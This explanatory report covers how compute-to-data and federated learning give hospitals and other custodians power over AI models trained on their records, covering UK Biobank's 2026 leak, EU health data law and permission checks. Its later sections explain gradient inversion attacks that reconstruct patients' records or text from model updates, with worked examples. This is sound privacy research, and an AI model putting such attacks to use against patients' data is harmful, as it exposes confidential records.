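# Compute-to-data training and the power of data custodians over AI models

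## What compute-to-data is and what powers it might give

Compute-to-data is a way of analysing data, or training an artificial intelligence model on it, in which the code goes to the machines that hold the data and only approved results come back. It suits records that their custodian cannot or will not hand over, such as hospital notes, scans, genomes and government files. The custodian is the hospital, archive or state agency that holds the data and is responsible for who uses it. The developer is the company or research team that wants to train a model on it.

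Training runs the records through a model many times and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its predictions improve. The weights then determine what the model does, and the model can run without the records. A custodian can therefore keep every record on its own premises and still have no control over the model trained on them. Promoters of compute-to-data tend not to mention this. The name comes from a product, Compute-to-Data, which Ocean Protocol (2020), a blockchain-based project for trading data, launched with the promise that owners keep control of their assets because the data never leaves the premises. That promise covers the data and leaves open whether the custodian also gains a say over the model.

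### Handing over a copy

In the older way of sharing data, the custodian vets an applicant, both sign an agreement, and the applicant downloads the files. After that, the custodian has to trust the recipient to keep to the agreement. *Bringing Code to Data* (Suver, Thorogood and colleagues, 2020) compares this method with newer ones and rates its security as weak, because copies multiply across institutions and countries, and the custodian can hardly audit them and struggles to withdraw data once it has been shared.

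UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers, worked this way for years. From 2012, according to its oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026), approved researchers could download data with names and other identifiers removed, under a contract that required them to delete it when their project ended. UK Biobank introduced a cloud platform in 2020 and in mid-2024 made it the only way for nearly all researchers to access the data. The committee's report, published in June 2026, still recommended audits to check whether researchers on finished projects had deleted their old downloads.

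Access through a platform is much easier to cut off than access to copies of the data. On 23 April 2026, after someone had offered participants' data for sale online, UK Biobank suspended the platform for all users and terminated every analysis running on it, but it could not cut off access to the copies on other people's computers.

### One environment that holds the data

Compute-to-data has two main forms. In the simpler one, a single locked computing facility holds the data and approved people work inside it. The general name for this is a secure research environment, but official documents also call it a trusted research environment, a secure data environment or a secure processing environment.

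Such a facility can let researchers log in and look at individual records but not download them. A stricter version keeps the records hidden. Researchers send in their code, and the custodian runs it and returns only the outputs. Biomedical researchers call this "model to data". Justin Guinney and Julio Saez-Rodriguez made the case for it in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2018, drawing on the DREAM Challenges, a series of open competitions in which teams build algorithms for medical problems.

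*Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* (Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) describes how one of these worked. The Digital Mammography Challenge asked teams to detect breast cancer in screening images. Its main data set, from the health provider Kaiser Permanente Washington, held 640,000 images of about 80,000 patients, and the terms of use barred the organisers from distributing them. Instead, each team submitted separate containers for preparing the images, training the model and making predictions, and the organisers ran these in a protected cloud. Containers are sealed software bundles that run the same way on any machine. Over seven months, 57 teams submitted 310 models. Entrants could neither view the images nor interact with their programs during training (*Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*). They did receive log files, which the organisers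 limited in size and read for leaked data.

Suver and colleagues point out that under compute-to-data, the custodian has to clean and label the data alone, since nobody else can see it, and also has to maintain the computing environment. Most of the benefit, however, goes to the user. Developers must also trust the custodian with unpublished code. Suver and colleagues recommended the approach only where other kinds of sharing would not work.

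Most British facilities of this kind judge access by the Five Safes. The UK's Office for National Statistics and other data providers developed this framework in the 2010s, and a range of health research environments took it up in 2020, according to the UK Data Service. As the Five Safes website frames them, the five are questions about a proposed use of data, and a custodian wants these answers:

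- Safe projects: the use is appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible.
- Safe people: the researchers have the training and the trustworthiness to use the data properly.
- Safe data: the data carries little risk of disclosing anyone's confidential information.
- Safe settings: the facility limits unauthorised use and mistakes.
- Safe outputs: the results that leave do not disclose confidential information.

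A custodian weighs all five together and can relax one if it tightens another. HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework* describes them as adjustable controls rather than binary settings. They do not require the data to stay with the custodian. UK Biobank, for example, considers its years of downloads to fall within the framework because of its vetting, its contracts and the removal of identifiers.

For a trained model, the gap lies in the last question, which concerns only disclosure. A model that reveals nothing about any patient would pass even if it gave every patient poor advice. The custodian can ask about the model's purpose under "safe projects", but the model does not yet exist at that point.

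### Federated learning across many sites

The second form, federated learning, suits data held in many places. One hospital may have too few cases of a disease to train a good model, while a group of hospitals may have enough but no lawful or affordable way to pool them. In federated learning, each site trains the same model on its own records and sends out only the changes to the model. The group of custodians is called a federation.

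McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, not hospitals: they wanted to learn from what people type and photograph without collecting it. Their method, federated averaging, proceeds in rounds. A central server sends the current weights to a selection of sites. Each site trains that model further on its own data and returns its adjusted weights. The server then averages what it has received, giving more say to sites with more records, and begins the next round with the result:

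$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ stands for the weights that site $k$ sends back, $n_k$ for the number of records at that site, and $N$ for the total number of records across all sites.

Suppose a site with 10% of the records trains one weight to a local value of 2.0, while the value at the other sites averages 1.0. The new shared value is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.1. If the site had stayed out of the round, the shared value would have been 1.0. A site with 1% of the records and the same local value would have moved it only to 1.01.

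The sum shows that a typical member decides little. It can contribute or stay away, and its influence on the result is roughly its share of the records. McMahan and colleagues also acknowledge that participants must still place some trust in the server. The server chooses who takes part, holds the combined model, and receives updates that can leak information about the records behind them.

In 2020 Suver and colleagues described federated systems for health data as largely theoretical, but they no longer are. IDA Ireland's *Federated learning and its impact on healthcare and medtech* reports, for example, that an alliance of leading US cancer centres has launched a platform that trains models on clinical data from several institutions.

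### Four powers

A custodian that lets training code run on its data might hold any of four powers over the resulting model. These powers take effect at different times and depend on different conditions.

| Power | When it applies | What the custodian needs |
|---|---|---|
| To refuse a training job | Before training, or by stopping a run | Control of the data or of the machines |
| To inspect the model | During or after training | Access to the code, the weights or a working copy, and staff who can judge them |
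| To refuse the model's release | When the developer asks to take it out | Sole possession of the weights, behind an exit that someone checks |
| To require a change in its behaviour | After testing, or once the model is in use | A contract, a law or continuing control of the running model |

The cases so far suggest that these powers are distinct, and that a custodian who controls access to the data does not necessarily have all of them.

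A custodian can let code run on its data without being able to read it. According to its documentation, Ocean Protocol lets a developer mark an algorithm as private, so that it can run on a data set but nobody can download it. Suver and colleagues mention a similar scheme, in which the developer encrypts the code and a trusted third party unlocks it only when it runs, though they expect many custodians to insist on inspecting the code. Even full access to the code helps only if the custodian has staff who understand it. Reviewing it takes expertise in both data governance and computation, a combination that Suver and colleagues call rare.

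A custodian also can't control what leaves its platform just by choosing who gets access. UK Biobank vetted projects, bound institutions by contract and forbade researchers to download participants' data from its platform. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody screened the files. In April 2026, UK Biobank found three listings of its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. It believes that the people responsible altered the data and then exported it. In two of the three cases, the lead researchers said, someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's account. The exported files contained tables of health data, but model weights saved as a results file could have been exported the same way.

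Nearly 5,000 researchers used the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimated that closing that route by checking their files by hand would occupy about 80 people full time. Under the reopening plan in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), researchers would at first be unable to take any results out. A manual check with limited capacity would follow, then an automated one by early 2027.

In a federation, a hospital can inspect the shared model but can't control its release. Every site that takes part in a round receives the current weights, so the hospital can test the model on its own patients whenever it likes. If it dislikes what it finds, it can stop sending updates, but it has no technical means of recalling the copies held by the server and the other sites. A secure research environment that holds the only copy has more control over release, because it can refuse it without understanding the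 model.

The power to require a change in a model's behaviour is the hardest to get from the location of the data. Suppose a hospital finds that a model misses tumours in younger women. If the model is still inside the hospital's environment, the hospital can refuse to release it, which may persuade the developer to fix it. But the developer may also give up or train on someone else's data. If the hospital is one member of a federation, it can withdraw, but this shifts the averaged model only a little, and in a direction the hospital cannot choose. The hospital needs a contract or a law to oblige the developer to correct the model, and some way to inspect the model to know whether the developer has complied.

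### Who the parties are

In practice, several parties have a stake in the data, and their interests only partly overlap. The discussion so far has simplified this by treating the custodian as one body with one set of wishes.

Hospitals have money and credit to consider as well as security. Suver and colleagues list several reasons for withholding data, including its commercial and academic value and the cost of organising it. Ocean Protocol markets its product to data owners as a source of income. A hospital that has paid to prepare its records may well want to earn money by letting the resulting model leave its premises.

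A hospital or research charity that holds data often answers to a state body with its own veto. UK Biobank told researchers in *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* that its platform could not reopen until the government departments and agencies that supply health outcome data were satisfied with its security. On 22 October 2026 UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met the requirements, and that it was waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in mid-November that UK Biobank was still waiting. The same bodies had already used their leverage in 2025, when UK Biobank agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had output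 checks. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reported that NHS England took on legal liability for those records when the government approved their use in February 2026.

Patients have a different concern. Suver and colleagues argue that people have an interest in knowing who uses their data and for what, even when the user never sees a record. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential says it wants researchers to leave out the records of anyone who has opted out. It also wants only new medical knowledge to leave a secure environment, never the large model itself, which would rule out the release that a hospital might hope to sell.

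By themselves, patients can only withdraw one at a time. UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 participants after the data appeared for sale. By 22 May 2026, 276 had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed their withdrawal, far too few to alter a model trained on data from half a million people.

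## Deciding which training jobs may run

A custodian can first control a model before training, when a developer asks to run a job on the data. Reviewers can examine the job's purpose, the people who will do the work, the code, and the data it will use. If they approve the job, they keep some control while it runs because they can check its logs and suspend it. Each hospital in a federation can do this for itself. In the European Union, a law adopted in 2025 gives most of the decision to a public authority.

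That law is the European Health Data Space Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/327. Its rules on "secondary use" cover the reuse of health data for purposes such as research, statistics and policymaking. By 26 March 2027, each member state must name at least one health data access body, the public authority that will decide on applications. The rules apply from 26 March 2029, or from 26 March 2031 for genomic, clinical trial and some other data. No access body has yet used its powers under these rules.

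### The application and its purpose

Under the regulation, a developer applies to the access body, not the hospital. The developer must name the people who would see the data and describe the intended use, the expected benefit, the safeguards against misuse, and the records, tools and computing resources it needs. A developer who wants pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names, must also explain why anonymous data would not be enough. The application does not have to include the training code or a plan for testing the finished model.

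*D6.3 Guideline for health data access bodies on the procedures and formats* (Juuti, Amorim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an access body might handle an application. It is a non-binding guideline written for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project in which national health agencies are preparing for the new system. Staff first check that the application is complete and consistent, without judging its legality or its science, before it goes on to a full assessment.

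That assessment mainly concerns the purpose of the job, and the regulation allows six purposes. Three of them (public health tasks, policymaking and regulation, and official statistics) are open only to public bodies and those working for them. Anyone may apply for the other three, which are education, scientific research and the improvement of care. A company that wants to train a model will usually rely on scientific research, because the regulation includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" under that purpose. The research must serve public health, health technology assessment, or the quality and safety of care, medicines or devices, and it must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals.

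The regulation also prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm the people it describes, to set insurance premiums or loan conditions, to advertise, to develop harmful or addictive products, or to do anything that conflicts with national ethics law. A second TEHDAS2 guideline, *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026), explains that the list of permitted purposes is exhaustive but the list of prohibitions is not. An application that fits none of the six permitted purposes therefore fails even if no prohibition covers it. Andacheh and colleagues read "research" broadly, however, and accept AI development as long as it is scientifically rigorous and relevant to public health.

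A proposal to train a model that prices health insurance should therefore fail, while a proposal to train one that finds tumours should pass, regardless of how well that model turns out to find them.

### The people

The access body must also check that applicants have suitable qualifications and adequate protections against misuse. Its permit lists the individuals who may enter the secure research environment, who may not pass the data to anyone else.

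In federated learning, some people can affect what happens in a hospital's systems without ever entering them. McWeeney and colleagues (2026), who work at Oregon Health & Science University and the chipmaker NVIDIA, consider this from the perspective of American academic medical centres in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*. Their example is FLARE, NVIDIA's open-source federated learning software, which has four user roles. For high-risk data, they want hospitals to vet the people who administer the project and each site, and to give everyone only the access their role requires.

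American law is another reason to vet people. A Justice Department programme restricts the transfer of bulk sensitive data, including human genomic data, to certain "countries of concern" and to individuals who live in those countries or work for organisations there. Federated learning keeps the records where they are, but McWeeney and colleagues point out that a careless or malicious project lead could train a large language model that memorises them, and someone could later recover them by prompting the model.

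### The code and the data it uses

McWeeney and colleagues propose that a hospital's AI governance committee and its chief information security officer give each project two risk ratings, one for its data and one for its model. High-risk data includes identifiable patient records, genomes and data on rare conditions. High-risk models include large language models, other high-capacity networks and any model that directly affects patient care. The two ratings determine how much review the project gets.

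| Data risk | Model risk | What the governance review examines | What the security review requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, bias, memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, restricted roles, and encryption or added noise to protect model updates |
| High | Low | Memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, restricted roles |
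| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, bias, resistance to attack | Restricted roles, with closer scrutiny of project leads and site administrators |
| Low | Low | Expedited review | Restricted roles |

Suppose several centres want to train a simple decision-tree model on de-identified clinical data, for research only. Both risks are low, and the project gets a quick review. If they add genomic data, the data risk may rise to high, and the developer has to show that the model does not memorise records and can withstand attacks. A language model that advises doctors and learns from health records and genomes gets the full review. It would also need protection for its updates. One option is encryption that lets the server combine updates without reading them, which in NVIDIA's own benchmarks lengthened training by 20% and made messages 15 times larger.

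McWeeney and colleagues propose that the governance review include a step they call pretraining certification. Before the job runs on the federation, the developer would supply documents and computational notebooks showing how the training method behaves on public or simulated data. Reviewers could also attack a simulated federation to see whether it leaks. This would go much further than reading a statement of purpose. However, they offer the framework as an illustration and have not validated it, and two of them work for the company whose software it uses.

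Hospitals and developers also have conflicting interests in code review. FLARE can let a project lead send custom code to every site, an option called "bring your own code". Site administrators may see that code as a threat to their systems and patients' data. If they switch the option off, the lead has to ask staff at each hospital to install every change, which slows the project and gives each hospital another chance to object. The developer also takes a risk, because an intruder at any one hospital could copy confidential code or alter it to extract data or damage the model.

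Reviewers can also limit the data a job may use. The European regulation requires access bodies to provide only the data needed for the stated purpose, and to provide it in anonymous form if that is enough for the purpose. Inside the environment, users can reach only the data their permit covers. A job that trains a tumour detector, for instance, might get scans and diagnoses but no psychiatric notes.

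### Checking permission in every round

Training can continue long after a committee approves it, and during that time an ethics approval may expire or a hospital may leave the study. BloodCounts!, an international consortium that studies blood test data, built a platform called FLA3 to handle such changes. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) describes how FLA3 adds three functions to Flower, an open-source federated learning framework: authentication (establishing who is connecting), authorisation (deciding what they may do) and accounting (recording what was decided). In an earlier review of 89 federated learning methods for healthcare, the group found that 87 did not authenticate the participating machines.

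Each hospital's machine first proves its identity with a digital certificate issued to the institution. When it wants to do something, the central server evaluates a request with four parts: the hospital $h$, the action $a$ (training or evaluation), the study $s$ and the time $t$. The server permits the request only if three conditions all hold:

$$\text{Permit}(h,a,s,t) = \text{Approved}(s,t)\ \text{and}\ \text{Member}(h,s,t)\ \text{and}\ \text{Role}(h,a)$$

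The "Approved" condition holds if the study's approval has not expired. "Member" holds if the hospital belongs to the study and its membership has not expired. "Role" holds if the hospital's role allows the action. Participants may train and evaluate, while observers may only evaluate. The server refuses the request if information is missing or it can't check a condition.

The server runs these checks when a hospital's machine registers, when it joins a study, and in every training round before the updates are combined. If a hospital's membership expires after it has contributed to 40 rounds, the server automatically leaves it out of the next one. What the shared model learned from the hospital in the first 40 rounds stays in the weights.

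FLA3 also logs every decision with the hospital, study, time and outcome. If the operator has set up a signing key, each entry carries a digital signature, so anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. An auditor can use the log to establish which hospitals had permission to train and when, but it does not record what the model learned from them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the authorisation rules with 47 artificial requests. Twenty-eight covered the ordinary rules, and 19 were attempts to get round them, for example by leaving out information or sending it in the wrong format. All 47 produced the expected decision. The same group wrote the rules, the software that applies them and the program that generated the tests, so the result shows that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules match the hospitals' real approvals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that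 the people who write the rules by hand can make mistakes.

They also installed the platform at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. Approvals for live training across those sites were still pending. To measure accuracy, they simulated a federation with 54,446 blood samples from 25 English donation centres and trained a small neural network to predict iron deficiency from a routine blood count. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models trained at a single centre averaged 0.845. Federated training raised the average to 0.872, the same as pooling all the data.

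Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcing permissions does not reduce accuracy. This is plausible, because the checks would affect the model only by excluding someone from the training. But they did not run the same federated training without the checks, so they did not measure the checks' effect directly. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how much running time the checks add or how much money they cost.

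FLA3 has some gaps for a hospital that wants a veto. The request identifies the hospital, the action, the study and the time, but does not specify a program or a table of data. The study's code arrives in a bundle that local staff don't have to install, which saves busy hospitals work but also removes a natural point at which someone might read the code. The authorisation software runs on the central server, so a hospital depends on the server's operator to apply the rules. As a cruder control, the hospital can stop connecting to the server, because its own machine opens every connection.

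### Stopping a job under European law

The European system is designed first for stand-alone environments. A non-binding TEHDAS2 specification sets minimum requirements for these and treats federated computing as a target. An environment must keep logs that identify who entered and what they did for as long as audits require, and it must keep access records for at least a year.

If a developer breaks the rules, the access body can revoke its permit and stop the processing, but must give the developer up to four weeks to respond. It can also exclude the developer from all data in the European system for up to five years. Using data for a prohibited purpose, or extracting personal data from the environment, can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Access bodies will notify each other of revocations and exclusions through a shared IT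 tool. According to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026), the European Commission put forward draft specifications for this tool on 1 September 2026.

Such penalties matter more to a company than the loss of a single job, because a developer that needs hospital records from many countries can't easily do without them for five years. But all of these powers belong to the access body. A hospital that suspects misuse can report it, and the access body decides what to do.

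### What is left to the hospital

The access body has three months to decide on a complete application. Once it issues a permit, the hospital must supply the data within three months of the request. The regulation sets this deadline, and the access body can extend it by up to three months. After the data arrives, the access body has two months to make it available. Without an extension, a developer could start work about eight months after applying.

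A hospital that withholds data to obstruct its use, or misses the deadline, faces a penalty for each day of delay. If it repeatedly fails to cooperate, the access body can bar it from applying for other custodians' data for up to five years, during which it must still supply its own. Breaches of the duty to supply can also bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, although each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies, which would include many hospitals. The hospital also can't use high fees to keep out developers it doesn't want, because fees must be in proportion to the cost of making the data available. A TEHDAS2 guideline for hospitals and other data holders mainly covers what they must do after the decision.

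Hospitals keep some influence over the decision, partly through the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property. A hospital can identify the parts of a data set that contain them and explain why those parts need special treatment. The access body then chooses the safeguards, which may include a contract between the hospital and the developer. If no safeguard can adequately address a serious risk, the access body must refuse access to that data. A hospital that disagrees with the access body's decision can complain. These rules protect the hospital's commercial interests, but they do not let it object that a model might be unsafe or that patients would dislike its purpose.

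A hospital may also become a "trusted health data holder" if its country offers that status and it has a compliant secure environment and staff who can assess applications. When an application concerns only the hospital's data, the access body may forward it, and the hospital has two months to assess it and propose a decision. The hospital must use the same criteria as the access body, so it can't add its own reasons for refusing, and the access body doesn't have to follow its proposal. If the access body grants the permit, the hospital prepares the data and hosts the developer's training in its own environment.

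Juuti and colleagues note that the regulation does not replace existing arrangements or contracts. A hospital can still work with developers outside the permit system, where it can set terms or refuse. But a refusal will matter less after 2029, because the developer can then apply to the access body for the same records.

### What approval can predict about a model

A competent reviewer can learn what a job is meant to do by reading its training code. The code shows which fields the job reads, what it trains the model to predict, how large the model is, and whether the program tries to copy records or open an outside connection. Size matters because a larger model can memorise more. The reviewer can't work out the final weights from the code, because they also depend on patterns in the records that nobody has listed in advance. For example, the code for training a model to find tumours is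 the same whether the scans include many younger women or hardly any.

In the BloodCounts! simulation, all the models had the same design and the same task, so a reviewer would have had no reason to approve one centre's job and reject another's. Yet when each centre trained alone, the median score for an English region ranged from 0.759 to 0.876. Some of that spread may come from differences between the donors used for testing, and some from centres having too little data. A reviewer could not have told from the code which regions would do badly, or that federated training would narrow the range to between 0.844 and 0.909.

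McWeeney and colleagues propose certifying methods on public data, which would catch a method that is prone to memorising or that fails on a particular group. They still want the same assessments repeated on the final model before anyone deploys it.

Purpose is an even weaker guide, because it describes only what the developer intends. A model approved for research on heart disease might later help an insurer spot expensive customers. The European regulation prohibits processing the health data for that purpose, but the article containing the prohibition does not mention running a model trained on the data. An access body can attach "any specific conditions" to a permit and might try to use them to restrict the model, but it is uncertain whether such a condition would bind someone who obtains the model later.

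### Strongest control or formality

Admission is arguably the strongest point of control because it comes before training, when the developer has no model and the custodian has all the data. If the custodian refuses a job, there are no weights to recall or copies to trace. Ordinary paperwork can be enough to delay a job. The BloodCounts! platform was installed in four countries, but live training could not start until the approvals came through. Checks in every training round let a custodian withdraw permission later, but only for the remaining rounds.

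The opposing case is that reviewers mostly judge an applicant's description of a project, and applicants learn what to write. An access body must issue a permit once an application meets the legal criteria and the applicant has dealt with any risks to security, public order or confidential government data. The accepted purposes are broad, and none of the criteria concerns how well the model will work. Even a properly conducted review can fail later, as happened at UK Biobank, where lead researchers said that outsiders had used the accounts of approved colleagues. Review also controls only the jobs that go through it, and the English project to train a model called Foresight did not fully go through it.

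Both arguments hold, but for different powers. Admission gives real control over whether a job runs, provided that the reviewer is free to refuse. A hospital in a voluntary federation is free to refuse, an access body can refuse only within the legal criteria, and a hospital facing a European permit has almost no freedom to refuse. Admission gives all three much less control over how the finished model behaves, unless they make approval conditional on later tests. How often access bodies refuse will indicate whether their review is a formality. They must publish each refusal with its reasons and report every two years how many permits they issued and refused. The first of those reports is likely to appear in 2031.

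## What model updates reveal about the data

A hospital in a federation computes each model update from its patients' records, and someone who holds the update can sometimes reconstruct those records from it, which is called gradient inversion. This threatens both patients' privacy and the hospital's power over the developer, because a hospital can only withhold data that nobody else has. The problem mainly affects federated learning, because in a single secure research environment the updates stay inside with the data.

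### Recovering one record by division

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how fast the model's error would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest model, a single layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias:

$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

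Suppose this model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, and it trains on one patient who has had 3 earlier admissions and stayed 5 days, so $x = (3, 5)$. Let $s$ be the error signal, the rate at which the error $L$ changes as the output $z$ changes. If $w_1$ rises by a small amount, $z$ rises by $x_1$ times that amount, so the gradient for $w_1$ is $s$ times $x_1$. If the bias rises, $z$ rises by exactly as much, so the gradient for the bias is $s$ itself. Dividing one by the other removes $s$ and leaves the patient's record:

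$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = s\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = s, \qquad \frac{\partial L / \partial w}{\partial L / \partial b} = x$$

With an error signal of 0.2, the hospital's gradients are (0.6, 1.0) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. Anyone who receives them can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to recover the input values, 3 and 5.

Sending changed weights instead of gradients, as sites do in federated averaging, doesn't help. After one training step, the server can subtract the weights it sent out from those it got back. If each step is 0.1 times the gradient, the differences are (−0.06, −0.10) and −0.02, and dividing the first two by the third again gives 3 and 5.

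Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that this also works for deeper networks, as long as they consist of layers of this kind and the error signals aren't all zero. Most image models begin with other kinds of layers, so division recovers only the intermediate values that enter the final layer, not the image.

Sites also usually average the gradients of several records, called a batch, before they change the weights. Suppose a second patient, with 1 earlier admission and a 1-day stay, produces the same error signal. That patient's gradients are (0.2, 0.2) and 0.2, and the averages for the two patients are (0.4, 0.6) and 0.2. Division now gives (2, 3), which is the average of the two patients' values. Many other pairs of patients would give the same result.

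Averaging patients' records together does not necessarily hide them. A real layer can have thousands of outputs, each with its own error signal, so each output gives a differently weighted average of the same records. With enough of these averages, an attacker may be able to recover the individual records.

### Guessing until the update matches

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, attacked networks for which division does not work. The attacker already knows the model and starts with random noise as a guess at the record and its label. The attacker computes the gradient that this guess would produce, measures how far it is from the gradient the site sent, and adjusts the guess to bring the two closer:

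$$\hat{x}, \hat{y} = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \nabla L(x', y') - \nabla L(x, y) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the real record and label, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the guess. As the guess improved, noise turned into almost exact copies of small pictures of digits, objects and faces. The method also used the gradients of the language model BERT to recover sentences from a conference website nearly word for word. It worked on batches of up to 8 images and on images of up to 64 × 64 pixels. The networks were untrained, with random weights, and Zhu and colleagues had altered the image networks to make the optimisation easier.

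Geiping and colleagues tested conditions closer to real training. They compared only the direction of the two gradients, ignoring their size, which shrinks as a model learns, and they favoured guesses with smooth areas, as photographs tend to have. They also assumed that the attacker knew the labels. Their method recovered recognisable single photographs from a trained network 152 layers deep. When they tried it on a batch of 100 small images, most of the results were unrecognisable, but a few were easy to identify.

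Leakage also varied between images. Photographs of a tench, a type of fish, were recovered clearly, while one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. A hospital that measures only its average leakage could therefore miss a few patients whose images leak badly.

### Why text can leak more

Doctors' notes may be easier to reconstruct than scans, because a language model takes in text only as tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that uses this vocabulary to check candidates instead of gradually improving a guess.

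The gradients of the model's first attention layer are weighted mixtures of the embeddings in the batch, much as the gradients in the example above were mixtures of patients. The attacker tests whether each token in the vocabulary has an embedding that could have contributed to those mixtures. Tokens not in the batch almost never pass. The attacker then uses the second layer's gradients to put the tokens in order, extending each sentence one token at a time and keeping only the versions that fit those gradients.

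The attack can recover a batch exactly only if the batch contains fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers. Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers in each embedding, so the limit would be about eight notes of 500 tokens each. With this model, the attack recovered at least 98% of the words from batches of 128 short sentences. With GPT-2, a much smaller model with 768 numbers in each embedding, it recovered 0% to 30% of the words at that batch size. It still recovered about 95% with GPT-2 when a site made ten passes over 16 sentences before sending its update.

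Models such as BERT are harder to attack because they read a whole sentence at once, so the attacker can't build it up token by token. With only 8 sentences, recovery on BERT fell to between 37% and 74% of the words. The experiments used film reviews, other short sentences and court documents, not medical notes, and did not test differential privacy. The results still give hospitals reason for caution, because larger language models have larger embeddings and can leak more text at once.

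### How far the attacks reach in practice

The early image attacks relied on information that a real server may not have. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) examined two such advantages in the attack by Geiping and colleagues. The attacker knew the labels and was also given the exact figures used in batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch. Without those figures, the attack could not produce a recognisable version of a single large photograph.

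Huang and colleagues found that small batches of small images remained vulnerable when the attacker kept both advantages. They judged batches of fewer than 32 images unsafe in that case, even with some weak defences. They estimated that attacking a batch of 128 tiny images takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics card, so the computing required would not deter many attackers.

A hospital can also reveal the normalisation figures without meaning to. Sites often share a running average, which typically combines 90% of the previous value with 10% of the new batch's value. The server already has the previous value because it sent that value to the site. If the running average rises from 2.0 to 2.3 after one step, the batch's value must have been 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping these figures at the site.

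Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues at NVIDIA studied gradient inversion attacks on medical images in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022). They found earlier attacks impractical when sites update their normalisation statistics during training, as sites usually do. They then built an attack that estimates those statistics, and it succeeded against sites they classed as "high-risk". The attack becomes harder as a site trains for more steps before sending its update, and a hospital with a large data set would normally train for many.

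The attack starts from a typical image of the right kind, such as a chest X-ray, so its results are hard to interpret. A reconstruction that begins as a chest X-ray will probably end up looking like one, whether or not the update revealed anything about the patient.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, separated the two sources of information by starting the attack from the real image with a known amount of noise added. For three of the five networks they tested this way, the final reconstruction was only as good as the starting image, which suggests the gradient contributed little.

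They also attacked five modern image classifiers in their standard form, under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per batch and its label known. Only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image, and when they added a second image to the batch, the reconstruction became noise. Three object detectors trained in the normal way also resisted the attack.

This is the best evidence that large, modern image models leak less than the early demonstrations implied, but it has limits. Most of the team work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. They tested a single target image in each setting and did not give the attacker a trained image generator, which can make attacks considerably stronger. They also warn that common medical-imaging setups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

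Research on attacks has expanded beyond single images. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks on large batches, on text, and on the combined leakage from many rounds of training. Reconstruction is probably a small risk for a hospital that trains a large image model on big batches, but it is a much greater risk for one that fine-tunes a language model on a few notes at a time.

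All these experiments assume that the server runs the training correctly and only studies what it receives. A server that tampers with the training can extract far more, although sites can sometimes detect the tampering.

### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the combined update, so each site can hide its own. Suppose hospital A's update is 5 and hospital B's is 3. The two hospitals agree on a secret random number, 7. Hospital A adds it and sends 5 + 7 = 12, and hospital B subtracts it and sends 3 − 7 = −4. The server adds 12 and −4 and gets 8, the correct total, without receiving the 5 or the 3.

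This technique is called secure aggregation. In a larger federation, every pair of sites can share such a number for every weight, and these numbers all cancel in the total. Real systems draw the numbers from a large range and use arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock, so that a masked update looks completely random. They also need a way to remove the numbers left uncancelled when a site drops out during a round.

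The sum of the sites' updates can still leak data. Huang and colleagues point out that a server can attack it as if it were a single site's update. This is usually harder because the sum behaves like an update from one very large batch. If ten hospitals each train on 32 images, the batch is effectively 320 images. For text, the tokens from all the hospitals would count towards the limit on exact recovery.

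Secure aggregation does not protect hospitals from each other when only two take part. If hospital A sent an update of 5 and learns that the total is 8, it can work out that hospital B sent 3. In a larger federation, the other members can work out one hospital's update in the same way if they all pool their own.

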